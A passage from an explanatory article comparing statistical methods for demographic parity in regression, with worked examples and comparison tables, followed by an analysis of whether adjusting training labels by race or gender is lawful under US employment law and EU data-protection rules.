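The labels still matter if a model also receives the group as an input. In the paper's extreme example, the label is a multiple of group membership, so a model given the group could predict the label perfectly even if the features contained no information about the group. The method therefore also requires the best prediction from the new features and the group together to be independent of the group.

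The resulting label adjustment equalises the spread of the part of the labels that the features can predict, whereas FaiReg equalises the spread of the labels themselves. In the earlier example, the labels had equal spreads, but the best predictions had SDs of 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. If the groups are equally large, multiplying the labels' deviations from their group mean by 0.75 in group A and 1.5 in group B gives both sets of predictions an SD of 0.6.

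The guarantee of full independence holds if the features follow a normal distribution within each group. Otherwise the maps equalise only means, variances and covariances. This equalises the mean and spread of a linear model's predictions, but a neural network's predictions could still depend on the remaining differences between groups. Whoever applies the maps must also know each new person's group, but can then pass on the data without that information.

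The paper compares the affine method with percentile matching of the finished predictions, using linear regression and a small neural network. On data from about 20,000 law students, the affine method had a slightly better trade-off with linear regression and a slightly worse one with the network. On data from 1,994 US communities, it had a slightly worse trade-off with linear regression and a slightly better one with the network.

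The affine maps took 0.8 seconds on the law-school data, compared with about 6,400 seconds for percentile matching. Much of that difference probably comes from the software used, since matching percentiles mainly requires sorting the predictions. In a harder test on the communities, the models predicted 11 outcomes at once, including rents, house prices and crime. Deleting race from the inputs removed almost none of the disparity in that test, while the affine maps did about as well as a similar correction applied to the predictions.

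### Changing the training objective

An analyst can instead leave the data alone and require the model to be fair during training. Agarwal and colleagues developed an early general method of this kind. It minimises the prediction error while requiring that, at every cut-off, the share of each group above it stays within a chosen tolerance of the overall share. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Divide the range of scores into a grid of cut-offs, of which there were 40 in the experiments.
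2. Train a model and measure how far each group's share above each cut-off differs from the overall share.
3. Raise the penalty wherever a difference exceeds the tolerance.
4. Train a new model with the new penalties, and repeat until further rounds bring little improvement.

The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds, so two people with identical features can receive different scores. The analyst needs to know each person's group during training, but not for new people unless group is one of the features. In theory, the error and the violations of the constraint are guaranteed to approach the best achievable values as the data grow, though more slowly for small groups. The guarantee holds when the algorithm can solve the training problem in each round exactly, though exact solutions are often slow to compute.

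A faster version approximates that problem with ordinary least-squares regression. In each round it replaces the labels with new targets, calculated from each person's original label, their group and the current penalties. It therefore adjusts labels, as FaiReg does, but keeps adjusting them in response to differences that remain in the predictions.

A short derivation, not taken from the paper, shows how far the labels may have to move. Suppose the analyst wants the most accurate linear model whose predictions have no correlation with the group. Adding a penalty λ × Cov(f, S) to the squared error has the same effect as training on Y − (λ/2)S, which changes the label gap and nothing else. By the formula for the prediction gap, the gap disappears when the label gap equals

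−(1 − R²)·d·b / R².

In the hiring example with experience and hair length, R² is 1/3 and d·b is 0.5, so the required label gap is −1, which means the men's one-point advantage in the labels would have to become a one-point disadvantage. The resulting model gives experience and hair length a weight of 0.25 each.

Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with this kind of zero-correlation linear model on the law-school and crime data. It achieved better combinations of accuracy and parity on both. This is not surprising, because the linear model controls only the average gap, while they measured the gap at every cut-off. The loss of accuracy was larger on the crime data. On US census data, an older method for fair classification did slightly better than theirs.

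### Penalising the gap in averages

Full parity is unnecessarily strict for an analyst who wants only equal averages. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* therefore minimises

E[(Y − f)²] + α Var(E[f | S]).

The second term is the variance of the average prediction across values of the protected attribute, and α sets its weight. For two groups, the weighted term equals α × q(1 − q) × gap², where q is one group's share of the data. Unlike FaiReg's covariance term, it is smallest when the gap is zero and rises again if the gap reverses. The two methods can still produce the same model. In the earlier single-feature example, α = 2.5 gives a prediction gap of 0.4, as mean-adjusted labels do.

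The penalty is easy to calculate for a few groups, but not for age or for a combination of several percentages, because hardly any cases share the same value. The method handles such attributes by training a second model to predict the first model's output from the protected attributes. If the second model's predictions vary little, average scores depend little on the attributes. Because the first model keeps changing, the second has to be updated throughout training. The paper proposes two algorithms for this, FBO and ITD. Models trained with either algorithm can score new people without their protected attributes. However, the method is designed only to achieve mean parity.

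The main test on real data used the same 1,994 communities from the Communities and Crime dataset. The protected attribute was a profile of ten percentages covering race, age, foreign birth and limited English. The models predicted violent crime from 72 other features, and the researchers repeated the test with five splits of the data.

The baseline for the new algorithms was GDP*, an adapted version of an older method that estimates the average prediction by smoothing. With a moderate emphasis on fairness, FBO's mean squared error was 0.020 lower than GDP*'s and the variance of its average predictions was 0.062 lower, on labels with a variance of about 1. The weighted sum of these two measures was lower for FBO in all five splits. With a heavy emphasis on fairness, FBO's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and ITD did worse than GDP*.

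A much simpler method, which penalises the covariance between a linear model's predictions and the protected attributes, achieved about as good a trade-off as FBO and ITD over most of the range. Its full search for the best settings took 0.6 seconds, while training took 9 seconds with FBO and 47 with ITD. The newer algorithms should help most when average predictions change along a curve that a linear penalty cannot detect. In a simulation built to have this property, FBO came close to the best possible trade-off and the linear penalty did not.

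ITD also performed best most often on 21 other datasets, where the researchers treated ordinary numerical features as protected attributes. None of these experiments included label adjustment, so they do not show how much accuracy or fairness FaiReg loses by being simpler.

### Changing the predictions

Correcting the finished predictions requires no retraining, so an organisation can do it even with a model it bought. If the organisation knows everyone's group, it can match percentiles, as described earlier, to achieve full demographic parity with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. Matching percentiles also preserves the order of people within each group.

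The problem becomes much harder when the organisation does not know the group or may not use it. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, analysed the most accurate fair prediction for two groups in this case. They show that it depends on only two quantities. One is the ordinary prediction, E[Y | X]. The other is proportional to

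P(group 1 | X) / p₁ − P(group 2 | X) / p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. It measures how much more typical a person's features are of one group than of the other. Two people with the same ordinary prediction can therefore receive different fair scores because one of them looks more like a typical woman. The correction can also reverse the order of two people in the same group. Divol and Gaucher conclude that the best fair rule indirectly treats people differently by group, which supports what Lipton and colleagues found with hair length.

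They also show that a single fair score may not be the best basis for decisions at every cut-off. In some cases, the most accurate fair rule for accepting a few candidates accepts someone whom the most accurate fair rule for accepting many rejects, so no single ranking can match both rules. This problem does not arise when the rule is allowed to use each candidate's group.

*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) gives a practical algorithm for this setting. The algorithm needs an ordinary prediction and an estimated probability of belonging to each group, both calculated from the features. It limits the final scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10, and learns a correction for each combination of score and group. Learning these corrections uses the features of additional people but not their labels.

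The algorithm then draws each person's final score at random. Scores near the ordinary prediction are most likely, but the corrections make a score less likely for people who resemble a group that would otherwise receive it too often. If both estimates are exact, the share of each group that receives a given score stays within a chosen tolerance of the overall share. This guarantee weakens if the model estimates group membership badly. The randomness adds at most log(k)/β to the squared error, where k is the number of possible scores and a higher β means less randomness. With 41 scores and β = 1,000, that is less than 0.004. The authors report that their experiments agree with the theory.

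### Parity only where decisions are made

An employer who only invites people scoring above 0.7 may not care whether the groups' scores also match near 0.3. The localised constraints of Charpentier and colleagues fit this case because they require the scores to match only at chosen quantiles or cut-offs.

A worked example, which is not from their paper, shows how little this can change. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and their predictions are normally distributed with means of 0.55 for women and 0.45 for men and an SD of 0.1 in each group. About 6.7% of women and 0.6% of men score at least 0.7. If the employer knows everyone's gender, the correction with the smallest total squared change lowers women between 0.70 and 0.75 to just below 0.70 and raises men between 0.65 and 0.70 to 0.70. About 2.3% of each group then qualifies.

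Only about 3% of the scores change. Full parity would move every score by 0.05, which makes its average squared change about a hundred times larger. But almost all of the 0.10 gap between the groups' average scores remains, and the groups may differ at any other cut-off. An employer who might later become more selective could require the two distributions to match everywhere above 0.7 and still leave most scores unchanged.

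### Training with the group, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor proposed a method in 2011 that uses a person's group in training but not in scoring. The analyst trains a model with the protected attribute as an input. To score a new person, the analyst calculates one prediction for each possible group and averages them, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. Everyone with the same other features therefore receives the same score.

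In a linear model, averaging keeps the features' within-group slopes, b, and replaces the groups' separate constants with a single one. The remaining prediction gap is therefore d·b, compared with (1 − R²)·d·b for mean-adjusted labels. Unlike label adjustment, the method does not give a feature weight for being a proxy, so hair length gets none in the hiring example.

The next table compares several methods on that example. The last three columns give the mean squared error against the true labels if none, half or all of the one-point label gap is bias. These figures come from the earlier formulas, not from a published experiment.

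| Method | Weight on experience | Weight on hair length | Prediction gap | Error, no bias | Error, half bias | Error, all bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.58 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Mean-adjusted labels | 0.42 | +0.08 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Zero-correlation constraint | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Group averages subtracted from features | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
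| Group averaged out | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

If the whole gap is bias, mean-adjusted labels give the lowest error of the methods that do not use the group in scoring. Subtracting group averages from the features gives an even lower error, but it requires knowing everyone's group. Matching the percentiles of predictions from a model that uses the group would give the same result as subtracting the averages. If half of the gap is bias, averaging out the group is the most accurate method, because the true gap is then 0.5, the amount that men's extra experience explains.

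Pope and Sydnor's method suits an analyst who considers group differences in the features legitimate and wants to remove only the part of the gap that those differences don't explain. It does little to improve parity when the features explain most of the gap. Tierny and colleagues tested linear models with within-group slopes, which are equivalent to this method. On two of three datasets, these models were hardly fairer than models that left out the group variable.

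### The methods side by side

| Method | What it guarantees | Group needed for new people? | What tests or examples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted labels (FaiReg) | Equal label means and variances, but not equal predictions | No | Removed most of the gender correlation and about half of the race correlation in interview scores |
| Features standardised by group | Mean parity for linear models | Yes | Accuracy unchanged, but gender still recoverable |
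| Quantile repair of features | Same distribution for each feature separately | Yes | A related method left some dependence in new data |
| Gendered features dropped | No formal guarantee | No | Gender hidden, but accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.38 |
| Affine maps of features and labels | Full parity if features are normal within groups | Yes | About as good as percentile matching |
| Constraint at every cut-off | Approximate full parity | No | Better trade-offs than a zero-correlation linear model |
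| Penalty on the gap in averages | Mean parity as the penalty grows | No | Among the best on crime data, but so was a simpler linear penalty |
| Percentile matching of predictions | Full parity | Yes | Largest difference on crime data fell from 0.45 to 0.08 |
| Correction using estimated group | Approximate full parity if estimates are accurate | No | Experiments agreed with the theory |
| Parity at one cut-off | Equal shares above that cut-off only | Yes, in the example above | About 1% of the squared change of full parity |
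| Group averaged out | No reward for proxies in linear models; gap of d·b remains | No | Little gain in parity on two of three datasets |

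## Is it lawful to adjust labels by group?

US law does not clearly settle whether an employer may train a hiring model on labels adjusted by race or gender. Congress banned a very similar adjustment in 1991, but the ban concerns job applicants' own test scores. FaiReg changes only the training labels, and no court appears to have decided whether this difference makes the method lawful.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on employment discrimination, creates two kinds of liability. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group defined by one of these traits, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer whose model gives Black applicants lower scores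 may therefore face a disparate-impact claim for leaving the model alone and a disparate-treatment claim for correcting it.

### Test scores adjusted by race

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, used the General Aptitude Test Battery to choose which job seekers to refer to employers. Black applicants scored about one SD below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half an SD below. According to Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the Service feared that employers would avoid a test with such unequal results. It therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within one of three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th.

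The Justice Department threatened to sue the Service for discriminating against the other applicants. In 1986 the two sides agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a panel of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. In the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989), the panel describes the percentiles as equivalent to a linear transformation that gives every group the same mean and variance. FaiReg applies the same operation to training labels instead of applicants' scores.

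The panel found that the test predicted supervisors' ratings of job performance only modestly, with an average correlation of about 0.3. It also found that the test did not generally underrate Black workers, and if anything slightly overrated them. Even so, it recommended continuing to adjust the scores, because the errors of a weak test fall more heavily on a group with lower average scores. The panel illustrated this with 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already in work:

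| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Without an adjustment, the test would have screened out half of the good Black carpenters. But Black carpenters who passed were more likely than white ones to perform poorly, so raising their scores would have made the test overrate them even more. The panel gave more weight to the good workers whom the test rejected. Gottfredson objected that any unbiased but imperfect test fails this standard when the groups' average scores differ. She also pointed out that low scorers of every race suffer from the same errors, while the adjustment helped only Black and Hispanic applicants.

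The panel estimated that the adjustment would reduce the test's accuracy only slightly. The next table assumes that the Service refers 20% of majority applicants, that minority applicants score 0.9 standard deviations lower on average, and that the test predicts performance equally well for both groups.

| Scores used | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with job performance |
|---|---|---|
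| Raw scores | 4% | 0.22 |
| Percentiles within groups | 20% | 0.20 |
| Adjustment based on the test's accuracy | 19% | 0.20 |

The adjustment in the last row adds (1 − r²) times the gap to each minority score, where r is the correlation between test scores and performance. The adjustment is zero for a perfect test and closes 91% of the gap when r is 0.3. When the panel assumed instead that the test overrated Black workers, converting scores to percentiles within each group lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.18.

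Congress banned such adjustments two years later. According to Gottfredson, the panel's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. When this became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already denying that their bill would lead to racial quotas, and they agreed to add a ban, which both parties supported.

The ban is in subsection (l) of the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995). It covers what employers do "in connection with" choosing or referring people for jobs or promotion. They may not change anyone's score on an employment test, set separate pass marks or "otherwise alter the results" because of a person's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

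### Does the ban cover training labels?

The law's wording gives a developer a reasonable argument that it does not prohibit adjusting training labels. Suppose a company trains a model on old interview ratings and raises the men's ratings by 0.05 in its copy of the data. The adjustment changes no past decision, and the people in the recordings may never have applied for a job, as in the First Impressions dataset. The model gives a new man and a new woman the same score if their features are identical. Under the Employment Service's system, by contrast, two people with the same raw score could receive 79 and 38.

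On the other hand, "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and a court could decide that a model trained on adjusted labels alters applicants' results indirectly. The effect can be almost the same as that of the banned practice. If the features fully reveal gender, the result is as if the company had added points to men's scores afterwards. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses the group openly, which supports this reading.

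Even if subsection (l) does not apply, the general prohibition of disparate treatment might. Another part of the U.S. Code makes an employment practice unlawful if race or sex was "a motivating factor" for it, even if the employer also had other reasons. Business necessity is not a defence against a claim of intentional discrimination. A company that adjusts labels by race would find it hard to deny that race played some part in how it designed its model.

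In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023), Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, who worked for the video-interview software company HireVue, classify all methods that transform data differently for each group as disparate treatment. They advise against using these methods to select applicants in the United States. Their definition covers changes to the outcome that a model learns to predict, so it includes label standardisation.

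The reason Rottman and colleagues give fits label standardisation less well. They object that an applicant's score rises or falls solely because of group membership, which is true when a company standardises the applicant's features by group but not when it adjusts only the training labels. They also defend two methods of their own, which use demographic data to build a model but not to score applicants. One removes features that contribute to group differences, and the other penalises differences between the groups' average predictions. They argue that neither method is disparate treatment because group membership is not an input to the model. Group membership is also not an input to a model trained on adjusted labels.

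It is also hard to draw a legal line between these methods, because a penalty on the gap in averages and an adjustment of the labels can produce exactly the same model, as the earlier example with one feature showed. If only one were lawful, two companies could give every applicant identical scores and only one of them would be breaking the law. A court might still treat the companies differently, since disparate treatment depends partly on why an employer acted.

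Booth and colleagues read the 1991 Act more broadly, as barring both direct and indirect measures of group membership from employment decisions. On that reading, using proxies would be a problem, as the model in the earlier hiring example did when it rewarded long hair. However, subsection (l) mentions only changes to test results, and banning every feature that correlates with gender would rule out most hiring models, including ones trained on unadjusted labels.

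### Designing a test or changing its results

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Court ruled that this was unlawful disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

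Label standardisation looks more like test design if the company does it before scoring any applicants. If the company instead scores applicants, dislikes the racial balance, retrains the model on adjusted labels and scores the same people again, the adjustment looks more like New Haven's decision. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), a federal appeals court extended the reasoning in *Ricci* to sex, so adjusting labels by gender raises the same issue.

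Some legal scholars argue that designers may take protected attributes into account. Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many ways of considering race when building a model don't discriminate against white people. In her view, only those that do would need the justification that courts demand for affirmative action. This argument is most persuasive when a company has evidence that its labels are biased. If annotators rated Black speakers 0.05 too low, correcting the error removes an advantage that white applicants should not have had. But if the gap reflects a real difference in performance, the adjustment is harder to distinguish from a preference.

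In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent treats race-aware model design as a form of affirmative action and concludes that existing law leaves some room for it. That conclusion has since become less certain because federal agencies now oppose voluntary affirmative action.

### US policy in late 2026

Federal agencies used to put more emphasis on disparate impact. In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explained how to assess adverse impact in AI hiring tools. It told employers that they could take steps to reduce any such impact they discovered while developing a tool. The document did not address whether those steps could include adjusting training labels by group, and the agency removed it from its website in early 2025.

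In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. That December, the Justice Department withdrew parts of its own regulations on disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that the guidelines hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers to make decisions based on race. In its view, an employer should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar requirements should count as job-related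 unless someone shows otherwise. The Justice Department described the opinion as helping to carry out the 2025 order.

The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, adjusting labels to equalise results between races would be intentional discrimination even if the company scored every applicant with the same model. By the same reasoning, the two methods that Rottman and colleagues consider safe could also be unlawful, since both are meant to reduce group differences. A company could reply that its purpose was to correct inaccurate ratings, but it would need evidence that they were inaccurate, and a gap between the groups' averages is not enough.

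By the end of June 2026, the EEOC had rescinded several of its own guidance documents on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*. By October it had also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on hiring practices, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

These changes do not repeal disparate-impact liability. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion leaves Title VII unamended and that private and state-law claims can continue. An applicant can still sue over a model that disadvantages one group. But for US employers, the risk of federal enforcement has fallen for leaving a racial gap in place and risen for adjusting labels by race to remove it. Collecting better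 ratings for everyone, such as from annotators who read transcripts without knowing the speaker's race or gender, would carry less legal risk because it involves no calculation by group.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the EU, a developer must first be legally allowed to use the group data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health and several other sensitive characteristics, unless an exception applies. For ethnic origin, one exception is explicit consent, but regulators doubt that people can consent freely when an employer asks them. Sex and age are not on this list, so a company can use them under the ordinary data-protection rules, which still require a legal basis and a specific purpose.

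The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an exception for correcting bias. Article 10(5) allows the provider of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes systems for selecting job applicants, to process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias.
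- The provider protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and limits and documents access to them.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

Label standardisation suits these conditions better than methods that need every new person's group, because it requires the protected attribute only for the training data. A company can adjust the labels and then delete the column that records ethnic origin. However, the company also needs the ethnic origin of the people in the test data to check how much of the gap remains in the predictions, so it should finish that check before deleting this information.

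The original exception covers companies that develop high-risk systems, but not employers that only use them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, extending it to users and to AI systems that are not high-risk. A developer of hiring software could rely on the exception under either version, but whether others can depends on which text is in force. Both versions cover only the use of the data. EU equality law separately prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, so a company may be allowed to process applicants' ethnic origin and still have to justify what its model does with the adjusted labels.
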